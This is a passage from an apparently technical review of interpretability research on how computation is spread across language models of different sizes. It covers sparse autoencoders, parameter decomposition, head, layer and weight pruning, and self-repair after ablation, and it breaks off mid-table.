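Feature splitting makes it difficult to find a dictionary size beyond which the number of features in use stops rising. In a larger dictionary, a broad feature often splits into several narrower ones, much as a larger model may split a neuron for capitals.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on their 67-million-parameter model with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of an MLP layer from its input. They compared dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 entries and found that the number of entries in use rose roughly in proportion to the dictionary's size. Both dictionaries were for the same model, so the increase can't mean that the model had more features.

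*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a more hopeful account. It proves that, for sufficiently well-behaved data, a dictionary approximately recovers the most common underlying features, and a larger one also recovers rarer features. A larger dictionary should then keep the features a smaller one found. But broad features have been observed to split as dictionaries grow, which is hard to reconcile with this account.

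A larger dictionary can work less reliably. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang et al., 2026) replaced the attention outputs in Qwen3-1.7B with SAE reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. Results were less stable with a dictionary of 65,000 entries than with one of 16,000, with the same number of active features in both cases. The paper suggests feature splitting as a possible cause but does not test it.

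### What the dictionaries miss

SAEs also leave part of the activations unexplained. Gao and colleagues fitted the reconstruction error at one layer of their GPT-4-series model with a formula that *The Geometric Wall* (2026) restates as

$$L(M,k) = A(k)\,M^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

where $M$ is the dictionary size and $k$ the number of active features. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but $B(k)$ is an error that no dictionary can remove at that level of sparsity. More training data doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) reports that the variance an SAE explains reaches a plateau for each dictionary size.

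The part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct can greatly affect the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a test in which Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with the reconstruction from an SAE with 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as it would have after 10% of its training compute.

Reported errors can also look much smaller than they are. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models, the largest being Llama 3.1 70B. A few activations in these models are so large that 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lies along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct that direction almost perfectly and get an excellent score while doing much worse on everything else. If the dominant direction has a share $w$ of the variance, then

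$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside the direction}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}$$

In Qwen2.5 7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Across the models, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%. The dictionaries had only four times as many entries as the residual stream has dimensions, so larger ones might explain more.

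This makes it risky to compare reported errors between models. Suppose two SAEs each leave 20% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. If that direction has 70% of the variance in one model and 97% in the other, the reported errors are 6% and 0.6%. Delisle and Tan found shares of about 70% in Gemma 2 9B and 97% in GPT-2, so the difference need not follow model size.

SAEs can also make a simple structure look distributed. They typically represented the dominant direction with many features, between 38 and 106 per model, rather than one. Ablating these features did a lot of damage, so they ranked among the most important. But they were largely artifacts of training. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in an SAE trained from different random weights. When Delisle and Tan started GPT-2's SAEs with one feature pointing along the dominant direction,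 the median number of these features fell from 65 to one.

Removing the dominant direction before training the dictionary made the most important features far more consistent across training runs. In the affected models, 73–99.5% of the top 50 features then had a counterpart in another run, but only 44–68% of all features in the dictionary did. Which features appear in a circuit, and how many, therefore depends partly on the training run that produced the dictionary.

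### Splitting weights into pieces

Whereas SAEs break up activations, Bushnaq and colleagues break up weights. Their pieces, which they call subcomponents, add up approximately to each weight matrix:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{T}$$

Each piece reads the input along one direction, $V_c$, and writes along another, $U_c$. Removing the pieces the model doesn't need on a given input, fully or partly and in any combination, must not change the output much. The method therefore searches for the removals that change the output most and trains the pieces to reduce that change.

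This requirement discourages feature splitting, because if the method split one mechanism into many narrow copies, switching the supposedly unneeded copies back on would distort the output. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

In their main decomposition, which counted pieces by a different criterion, about 10,000 pieces were in use across the model's 24 matrices, and an average of 205 mattered at each token position. When the researchers ran the model on just the pieces that mattered at each position, they reproduced it only roughly, and the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 with about 12% of its training compute.

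The first sign that attention pieces span several heads came from the size of their weights. In the layer the researchers examined most closely, no query or key piece had all its weight in one of the six heads. They caution that weight size is "only indirect evidence" of distributed computation, because a piece can have large weights in a head without performing the same function there.

They therefore tested attention to the previous token more directly. In several heads, one query piece and one key piece, both active on more than 96% of tokens, interacted most strongly at short distances. Ablating the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating most other query pieces had little effect. Removing the interaction between the two pieces eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head where that attention had been moderate or strong.

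### How the unit changes the answer

If attention to the previous token is typical of other behaviours, a behaviour that uses more heads or neurons in a larger model might still use the same number of directions or weight components.

It is easy to describe one behaviour compactly, though. If a thousand neurons together push the model towards an answer, we can always define the sum of their effects as one direction and count it as a single unit. Such units are informative only if they also describe many other behaviours compactly and ablations confirm that the model depends on them. SAEs and parameter decomposition are meant to meet the first condition by learning their units from general text rather than from one task.

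Percentages are harder to interpret when the units are learned, because the total number of units depends on the method. The 205 pieces are 2.1% of those in use but 0.5% of the 38,912 available. In Qwen-Scope, 50 active features are 0.15% of the dictionary for a 2B model and 0.06% for a 27B one. This drop comes entirely from the developers' settings, so it isn't evidence that the larger model computes more sparsely.

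A fair test of scale would need to compare models of several sizes, using units whose number is not simply determined by the size of the dictionary. Parameter decomposition seems to provide such units, but Bushnaq and colleagues report detailed results for only one language model, which has 67 million parameters.

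## How much of a model can be removed

Researchers can also test for concentrated computation more crudely, without identifying features or circuits, by removing part of a trained model and measuring how much worse it performs. Engineers call the removal pruning and mostly use it to make models smaller and faster.

Pruning works at three levels. Head pruning zeroes the output of chosen attention heads. Layer pruning deletes a layer's attention heads and MLP together, so the residual stream passes straight to the next layer. Weight pruning zeroes individual numbers in the weight matrices but leaves every head and layer in place. The percentages removed at different levels are not comparable. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom et al., 2026) points out that zeroing half of a model's weights can do less harm than removing an eighth of its heads, because weight pruning leaves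 each head with its most important weights, so the head keeps working.

### What a harmless removal means

Removing a head may do no harm because another head does the same job, because the head does nothing, because it does something the test didn't cover, or because self-repair makes up for the loss. If the removable heads are duplicates, the computation is distributed across more heads than those that remain, but if they do nothing, it is concentrated in the remaining heads. Removing two heads together helps to separate these cases, because it does harm if they duplicate each other but not if they are idle.

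### Pruning heads, from 2019 to a 66B model

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from an English–French translation model and from BERT, an early Google model with 144 heads. They had fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the part of the translation model that processes the English text, removing a single head made a statistically significant difference to translation quality for only 8 of the 96 heads, and half of those removals improved the translations.

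Removing heads cumulatively, starting with the least important, had little effect until about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's were gone. Performance then dropped sharply. Many heads could therefore be removed individually but not together, as one would expect from duplication or self-repair. Most layers worked with a single head, but leaving only one in the last layer that connects the French output to the English input lowered the model's score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by over 13 points from 36.

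Michel and colleagues also pruned a smaller translation model at different stages of training. After one or two passes through the data, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed. By the tenth pass, training had concentrated the computation in fewer heads, and from then on the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85–90% of its score.

In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) pruned OPT-66B, an open model from Meta with 4,608 heads. They tested it on 14 tasks, including science questions, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were gone. The model could lose fewer of its MLP layers, about 20% without worked examples in the prompt and about 10% with them. Removing 70% of the heads and 20% of the MLP layers together, over a third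 of all parameters, lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points when the prompt had no examples.

The studies used different kinds of model and different tasks, so the rise in the share of removable heads from 20–40% to 70% may not be an effect of scale. Which heads can be removed also depends on the task. Bansal and colleagues ranked the heads by their average importance on the 14 tasks and used that ranking to prune the model for two new tasks. The average ranking worked almost as well as a task-specific one on maths questions, but less well on LAMBADA, where the model has to predict the last word of a passage.

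### Heads that attend to nothing useful

Many heads may be dispensable because they have nothing to copy. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so it has to attend somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. Heads often put the unneeded attention on the marker at the start of the text, which carries no meaning, a pattern researchers call an attention sink.

Sok and colleagues measured how strongly each head does this. If $\alpha_{t,0}$ is the weight that position $t$ gives to the marker in a text of $T$ tokens, the head's sink score is

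$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\alpha_{t,0}$$

A score near 1 means the head attends to almost nothing else. In three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, removing any one high-scoring head barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. These heads were most common in the deeper layers.

They then removed the highest-scoring heads together. The table gives accuracy before and after removing 12.5% of heads, both as an average over eight multiple-choice benchmarks and on grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), where the model has to write out a solution.

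| Model | Multiple choice | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 64.8% → 64.1% | 39.2% → 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% → 66.9% | 49.1% → 44.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.9% → 64.3% | 86.1% → 31.7% |

The heads appear to do little on multiple-choice questions, but Qwen3 4B lost almost two thirds of its accuracy on maths without them. Sok and colleagues measured the sink scores while the models answered MMLU questions, so some heads may do little on those questions but contribute on others. The score is therefore good evidence that a head does little on the text used to measure it, but weaker evidence that it does little in general.

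Gemma 3 12B kept 93% of its maths accuracy after losing 12.5% of its heads, compared with 67% for Gemma 3 4B. With 25% of their heads removed, both models lost a little over 2 points on multiple choice. The larger model therefore tolerated pruning better on maths but not on multiple choice. The study did not prune heads in any model larger than 12B.

### Better perplexity, less recall

Pruning can improve one ability while destroying another. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, gave every head in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a switch and trained only the switches. The training penalised each active head, along with any rise in the loss on Wikipedia text. It turned off 729 of the 1,200 heads. Perplexity on other Wikipedia text from the same benchmark improved from 10.08 to 9.16. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better.)

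They then tested whether the model could still recite its training data. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. The full model did this for 5,540 passages and the pruned one for 473, a fall of 91.5%. Removing the 729 heads had improved perplexity, but most of the verbatim recall depended on them.

The fall in recall probably overstates how much the model forgot, because one wrong token makes a passage count as lost. A model that gets each token right 93% of the time, independently, reproduces a 32-token passage only 10% of the time. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found that the average gap between the model's top two logits on memorised text halved, from 7.68 to 3.86. That would be enough to cause at least one wrong token in many passages.

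The improvement in perplexity may not carry over to other text. Choosing heads by their effect on Wikipedia text is a mild form of training on Wikipedia, and the published scores come only from the benchmark used to choose the heads. The choice of heads clearly mattered, though, since removing 729 random heads raised perplexity to 146.82.

When the researchers repeated the pruning with LAMBADA, the switches turned off 558 heads in GPT-2 XL instead of 729, and the set of heads was different. In Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B, which both have 1,024 heads, pruning with Wikipedia removed 39% and 37% of the heads, while pruning with LAMBADA removed 24% in both. The benchmark affected the share removed much more than the size of the model did. The researchers kept the setting with the best perplexity rather than the one with the fewest heads, so the models could lose larger shares than these.

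### Deleting whole layers

Deleting a layer removes its contribution to the residual stream and also changes the input of every later layer. It should do little harm if the layer hardly changes the stream. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, therefore looked for the block of $n$ consecutive layers whose input and output point in the most similar directions, using the angle

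$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x_\ell \cdot x_{\ell+n}}{\lVert x_\ell\rVert\,\lVert x_{\ell+n}\rVert}\right)$$

They deleted that block, usually from the deeper half of the model, and then fine-tuned the model briefly to repair the damage. As they removed more layers, accuracy on MMLU held steady and then dropped suddenly to chance. The drop came after removing 45–55% of layers in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Larger models were generally more robust, and Llama 2 70B could lose about 40 of its 80 layers before accuracy dropped.

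The deleted layers had contributed to the model's performance, since the loss on ordinary web text rose steadily with each layer removed, even after fine-tuning. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy on grade-school maths and on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell as soon as any layers were removed. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the shallower layers hold much of the knowledge that MMLU requires and that the deeper ones help with reasoning.

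*ShortGPT* (Men, Xu et al., 2024) used a similar measure but no fine-tuning, and its results show the effect of size more clearly. With about a quarter of its layers removed, Llama 2 7B kept almost all its accuracy on MMLU (45.4% to 44.0%), but its score for summarising news articles fell from 19.4 to 0.7. Llama 2 13B's summarisation score fell only from 23.5 to 17.6. The Baichuan2 models showed the same pattern, dropping from 20.8 to 0.04 at 7B and from 25.0 to 15.1 at 13B.

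Sok and colleagues extended the comparison to 27 billion parameters. They removed the layers whose heads had the highest average sink scores, again without fine-tuning. The table shows how many times higher perplexity became.

| Layers removed | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 12.5% | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 25% | not tested | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| 37.5% | not tested | 229 | 12 |
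| 50% | not tested | 520 | 139 |

Larger models do better when 12.5% or more of their layers are removed, but the order reverses if the removed layers are the deepest ones, excluding the last. Removing 12.5% of the layers this way multiplies perplexity by about 4.5 in the 4B and 12B models and by 27 in the 27B model. Larger models may therefore have more layers they can do without, but be just as fragile when the wrong layers are removed.

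Kim and colleagues, cited in *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, found that the layers that look redundant in Llama and Qwen models change substantially with the objective used to pick them. This counts against treating redundancy as a fixed property of a model.

Removing layers also seems to damage newer models more. Removing a quarter of the layers from Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning raised perplexity above 1,000 with every method Sok and colleagues tried, including the one from *ShortGPT*. Meta trained that model on several times as much text as Llama 2 7B, so the result fits a suggestion by Gromov and colleagues that longer training leaves fewer spare parameters. The models differ in other ways too, but whatever the cause, a trend with size in one generation may not hold in the next.

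### Do deeper models compute anything new?

Larger models usually have more layers, which they could use for longer chains of computation or to spread the same computation over more steps. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, investigated which of these happens, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the later layers' outputs changed.

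Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what later layers computed a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed it little. The late layers still mattered for predicting the next token, but had almost no effect on how the model processed later tokens. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction and produces few results that other layers build on. Harder maths problems and questions with more reasoning steps did not shift computation to deeper layers.

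To compare sizes, they trained linear maps that predict the residual stream of Qwen2.5 14B from that of Qwen2.5 1.5B, for every pair of layers. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, such as the middle layers of each model. They see the larger model as a stretched version of the smaller one. This evidence is reasonable but incomplete. Both models start from the same tokens and end by predicting the next one, so some alignment by relative depth is likely anyway. A good match also doesn't rule out extra computation in the larger model that the smaller one lacks.

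Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated several of these tests on Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters. One measure uses the similarity between what a layer adds and what the stream already contains. A negative value means that the layer erases information, and a positive value that it strengthens what is there. They count the layers up to the point where the average turns from negative to positive as effective. These are the results for the chat versions on grade-school maths:

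| Model | Layers | Effective layers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 21 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 21 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 33 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 47 | 73% |

The count more than doubles while the share stays roughly constant, as the similar-layers account of scaling predicts. The models in the first two rows have the same number of layers and the same count, although one has nearly five times as many parameters, so the count seems to follow depth rather than size. Other measures are less steady. One, based on when the model's provisional prediction approaches its final one, put the transition at layer 20 for one dataset and layer 1 for another in the same 1.5B model. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

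Later work qualifies the claim that models use a fixed depth. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) tested models on working out family relationships from short stories. Models trained under fewer constraints used more layers to combine information and reached plausible answers earlier on easier questions. Csordás and colleagues had also found that small models trained only on maths processed later steps in deeper layers. Fixed depth may therefore come from training on general text rather than from the transformer design.

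The similarity between deep layers has proved harder to change. Men and colleagues traced it to the common practice of normalising the stream before each layer reads it. The stream keeps growing, so each new layer changes its direction less. But *DepthBench* (2026) compared several ways of normalising and found that representations were broadly similar across depth in five of them.

### Half the weights, or a single one

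Larger models can lose a large share of their individual weights with little harm to their predictions. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) pruned one layer at a time and adjusted the remaining weights to keep the layer's output as close as possible to the original. OPT-175B predicted text about as well with half its weights removed, whereas removing half the weights of the 125-million-parameter OPT model raised its perplexity by about a third. Perplexity generally rose less in the larger OPT models.

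This is the clearest trend with size at any level of pruning, but it is weak evidence of how many heads or neurons a task needs, since all of them remain in place. The OPT models also all trained on about the same amount of text, so the largest had the fewest training tokens per parameter. This could mean that more of its weights contribute little. The same caution applies to the finding that 70% of OPT-66B's heads could be removed.

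Yet a model that still works after billions of its weights are removed can fail when one particular weight is removed. Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight in Llama 7B to zero. The model could no longer write coherent text, its perplexity rose about a thousandfold, and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell to chance. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights did far less damage.

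A super weight sits in an early MLP layer and helps to produce a massive activation, a value in the residual stream that can be thousands of times larger than a typical one. Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that setting a few of these values to zero ruins a model's performance, but replacing them with their averages does almost no harm. The model depends on the large value, but the value carries almost no information about the particular text. Massive activations also tend to occur at attention sinks, the tokens that collect surplus attention.

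A super weight helps create a large constant that every later layer has learned to work with, so the damage from removing the weight doesn't mean that the model's abilities are stored in it.

Neither kind of outlier shows a clear trend with model size. Yu and colleagues found six super weights in the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini, the most of any model they tested, and fewer in several larger models. Massive activations occur in both small and large models.

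## Self-repair: how models respond to damage at different sizes

Studies of self-repair directly measure whether a model's remaining parts change to make up for the loss of others, whereas pruning shows only how much performance the model keeps.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it gave on other prompts. They then compared the layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top token with the total change in that logit after the ablation.

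For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would cause, even though later layers may also rely on that layer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues called this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

Late MLP layers, which lower the logit of the top token in the undamaged model, also responded by lowering it less after the loss of an attention layer that supports the token. The two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. At layer 23 of 32, compensation accounted for 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes, which measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the loss it restored.

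The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so self-repair doesn't require it. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout caused self-repair in GPT-2 small.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show that an ablation can be harmless for two different reasons. Suppose that one component writes $x$ and a later one writes $f$, so that the output is $x + f$. In what they call erasure, the later component always writes $f = -x$, so the output is zero with or without the first component. Alternatively, the later component may write nothing while the first one works and supply the missing $x$ when it fails. The later component is a backup only in this second case. An eraser is active during normal operation and writes nothing once the first component is removed.

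### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is drastic, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single attention heads while models read text from the Pile, the dataset behind Pythia. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}$ the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

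Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, measured on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. They found it in several model families and at several sizes, up to Llama 7B, but don't report whether it becomes stronger or weaker with size. Repair was rarely complete on average, and it varied a lot between tokens. For the same head, the rest of the model might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the whole loss on another.

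Some of the repair doesn't come from any component. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a normalising factor that grows with the length of the stream. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, because the head's output tends to point in a similar direction to the rest. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges every remaining contribution. If $S$ and $S'$ are the factors before and after the ablation, and no later component reads the head's output, then

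$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 of a logit of 10, and removing it makes $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is $+0.2$ and the second is $-0.51$, so the logit falls by 0.31 rather than 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect, but they treat this as a rough indication. To get a usable average, they capped each token's figure at 100%, because on many tokens normalisation restored more than the head had contributed. The average may therefore partly reflect complete repair on some tokens and little on others. The effect also depends on the ablation method. Setting a head's output to zero reduces the residual stream's norm the most, and it sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had supported that token.

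They also traced the erasure in MLP layers to individual neurons. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama 7B, the most helpful neuron in the last layer restored at least 10% of one head's lost effect in over 40% of cases, although the layer has 11,008 neurons.

The neurons that contributed most to self-repair varied from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined. About 40% of the neurons in the last layer also changed slightly after an ablation, but many of these changes cancelled out. A few neurons could therefore account for most of the net repair even though thousands of others also changed.

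### Copy suppression

The best-understood eraser is an attention head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that it behaves in much the same way on ordinary text. In "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict that "love" will be repeated. The head detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which helps make "war" the top prediction.

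McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's behaviour this explains by removing everything the head does except attend to strongly predicted earlier tokens and lower their logits. The remaining behaviour accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions.

Copy suppression produces self-repair as a by-product. In the IOI task, the name movers raise the logit of "Mary", and the suppressing head lowers it. When the name movers are ablated, the head has little to suppress and stops lowering the logit. After all three name movers were ablated, the two negative name movers together accounted for 39% of the self-repair by later components.

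Backup name movers respond to ablation through a different mechanism. They attend less to "Mary" when the name movers copy it, and attend to it more and copy it themselves after the name movers are ablated. It is only partly clear what carries the signal from the name movers to the backup heads, since removing the direction that represents the name itself changed most backup heads' behaviour very little.

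McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in GPT-2 medium and, in a weaker form, in Pythia.

### Standing opposition or idle backups?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like copy suppression. In their view, ablation releases an opposition that was already there, rather than recruiting idle parts. They tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether it was true or false. Every true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted.

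In each model, replacing the activations of just one or two neurons with those from the partner prompt removed 53–57% of the model's preference for the right answer. The last stage of this task is therefore highly concentrated even in models of this size, although these "core" neurons depend on earlier components for the relevant facts.

Ahmad and colleagues then changed the core's signal by degrees instead of deleting it. If $a$ is a core neuron's normal activation and $a'$ its activation on the partner prompt, they set it to

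$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron behaves normally. At 0 it has the halfway value, which doesn't distinguish the true statement from the false one, and at −1 it has its partner's value. At each setting they measured the contribution $E_r$ of a later unit $r$, usually a single neuron, by replacing its activation with the one from the partner prompt and seeing how much the verdict suffered. They found that

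$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

where $\text{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the core and $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly the unit responds to it. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative $\gamma_r$ a counterweight and one with a positive $\gamma_r$ a relay.

A counterweight with $\text{own}_r = -1$ and $\gamma_r = -2$ contributes −3 in the normal model, −1 without the core's signal, and +1 with the signal reversed. Its contribution changes in proportion to the change in signal, whereas the contribution of a backup that switches on would stay flat until the signal fell below some level. Someone who compared only the first two values would see an improvement of 2 and could mistake the counterweight for such a backup.

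Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the contributions at two others with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. Those two settings lay between the fitted ones, so this is good evidence against a sudden switch but doesn't rule out other smooth curves. The response levelled off beyond $\lambda = -1$.

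The ratio of counterweights to relays is weak evidence about the models as a whole, because the researchers chose units whose output weights promote or suppress words about truth. The four models are also too similar in size to show a trend with scale.

In the same test on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest. Most of the others were backup name movers, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13.

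A negative slope shows only that a head contributes more as the core's signal fades, not that it opposes the answer in the normal model. For example, a backup head with $\text{own}_r = 0.1$ and $\gamma_r = -0.1$ would follow the same law, contributing nothing at $\lambda = 1$ and steadily more as the signal weakens.

Measurements of the backup name movers suggest a third possibility. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that these heads together added 0.57 to the logit difference in the undamaged model and 1.68 after the three name movers were removed. The heads were therefore already contributing to the answer at a reduced level, rather than sitting idle or opposing it. Gong and colleagues call the heads "dormant", but the heads' response grew in steps as more name movers were removed, which is closer to what Ahmad and colleagues describe.

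Something similar may happen between whole layers. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) cites work by Patrawala and colleagues in which each layer partly cancels the previous layer's output, and cancels more when that output is larger. Together, these results make it more likely that most self-repair comes from parts that are always active, and less likely that models keep many parts in reserve. If so, self-repair is weak evidence that a model has spare copies of a mechanism.

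### An exact account of the damage

Few of these studies compare repair across model sizes. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) does so for IOI in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. All six give the correct name a higher logit than the other name on at least 99% of prompts, and each model's average difference is between 3.95 and 5.05.

They ablated retrieval heads, which attend to the correct name and raise its logit. Each component $i$ contributes $a_i$ to the logit difference $m$, measured with the final normalisation held at its undamaged value. Any remaining part of $m$ goes into a term $n$, so $m = \sum_i a_i + n$. Now split the components into the ablated heads $T$, the copy-suppression heads $C$ and all others $O$. After the ablation, the logit difference changes by

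$$\Delta m = \sum_{i \in T}\Delta a_i + \sum_{i \in C}\Delta a_i + \sum_{i \in O}\Delta a_i + \Delta n$$

The first sum is the lost contribution of the ablated heads. Gupta and colleagues call its size the deficit, $D$, so the sum equals $-D$. The second is the release of suppression, $R$, the third the backup response, $B$, and the last the effect of normalisation, $N$. If $H = -\Delta m$ is the harm to the output, then $-H = -D + R + B + N$, or

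$$H = D - R - B - N$$

This equation is true by definition in any model. What can differ between models is the size of each term.

Ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads removes between 1.3 and 3.7 logits depending on the model, so Gupta and colleagues compared the models at an equal deficit, where the logit difference would fall by 0.5 if the rest of the model didn't respond. In Pythia 410M, release, backup and normalisation add up to about 0.55, so $H = 0.5 - 0.55 = -0.05$, and the model favours the right name slightly more than before. In Pythia 12B they add up to about 0.12, so $H$ is about 0.38.

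Most of this gap comes from copy suppression. Releasing this suppression restores about 0.37 of the 0.5 logits in the 410M model, but only a little over 0.05 in the 12B model. The smaller model has much more suppression to release, about 1.1 logits before the ablation (25% of its logit difference), compared with 0.2 logits (5%) in the 12B model.

### A drop between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters

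Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison on 2,000 new prompts with a deficit of about 0.8 logits. The table splits the backup response into attention and MLP parts, and combines the MLP part with normalisation. All values are in logits, and the harm equals the deficit minus the three middle columns, apart from rounding.

| Model | Deficit | Release of suppression | Attention response | MLPs and normalisation | Harm |
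|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.04 | −0.23 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

The attention response offsets about 80% of the deficit left after release in the 410M model and about 9% in the 12B model. The three smaller models repair all of the damage, while the three larger ones repair 46%, 32% and 32%. Almost all of the change comes between 1.4B and 2.8B, where the number of layers also rises from 24 to 32 and the number of heads from 384 to 1,024.

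Release of copy suppression also matters far more in the 410M model than in the next two, where other attention heads make up for the whole loss. The two mechanisms seem able to substitute for each other. In the 1B model, one head produced at least 90% of the positive attention response. When the researchers held that head at its undamaged output, harm rose by only 0.10, but when they also held the copy-suppression heads fixed, harm rose by 1.04. The copy-suppression heads apparently release little normally because that one head has already restored the signal they respond to.

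Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models need more suppression because they overshoot. In the four smaller models, the preference for the right name over the wrong one peaks in the middle layers and then falls. In the 6.9B and 12B models it is highest at the end, so larger models may need less correction. Overshoot and suppression also tended to develop together during training in the four models with usable checkpoints.

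This plausibly explains suppression but not the overall drop in repair, since the 2.8B model overshoots and still repairs less than half of the damage. The overshoot also depends on the comparison. When the researchers measured the right name against the average of all other tokens, the preference peaked at the last layer in every model.

### More heads, less recovery

The larger models repair less although more of their heads are involved in the task:

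| Model | All heads | Retrieval heads | Share | Responding heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 98 | 26% | 9 |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 27 | 21% | 1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 105 | 27% | 14 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1,024 | 283 | 28% | 19 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 266 | 26% | 32 |
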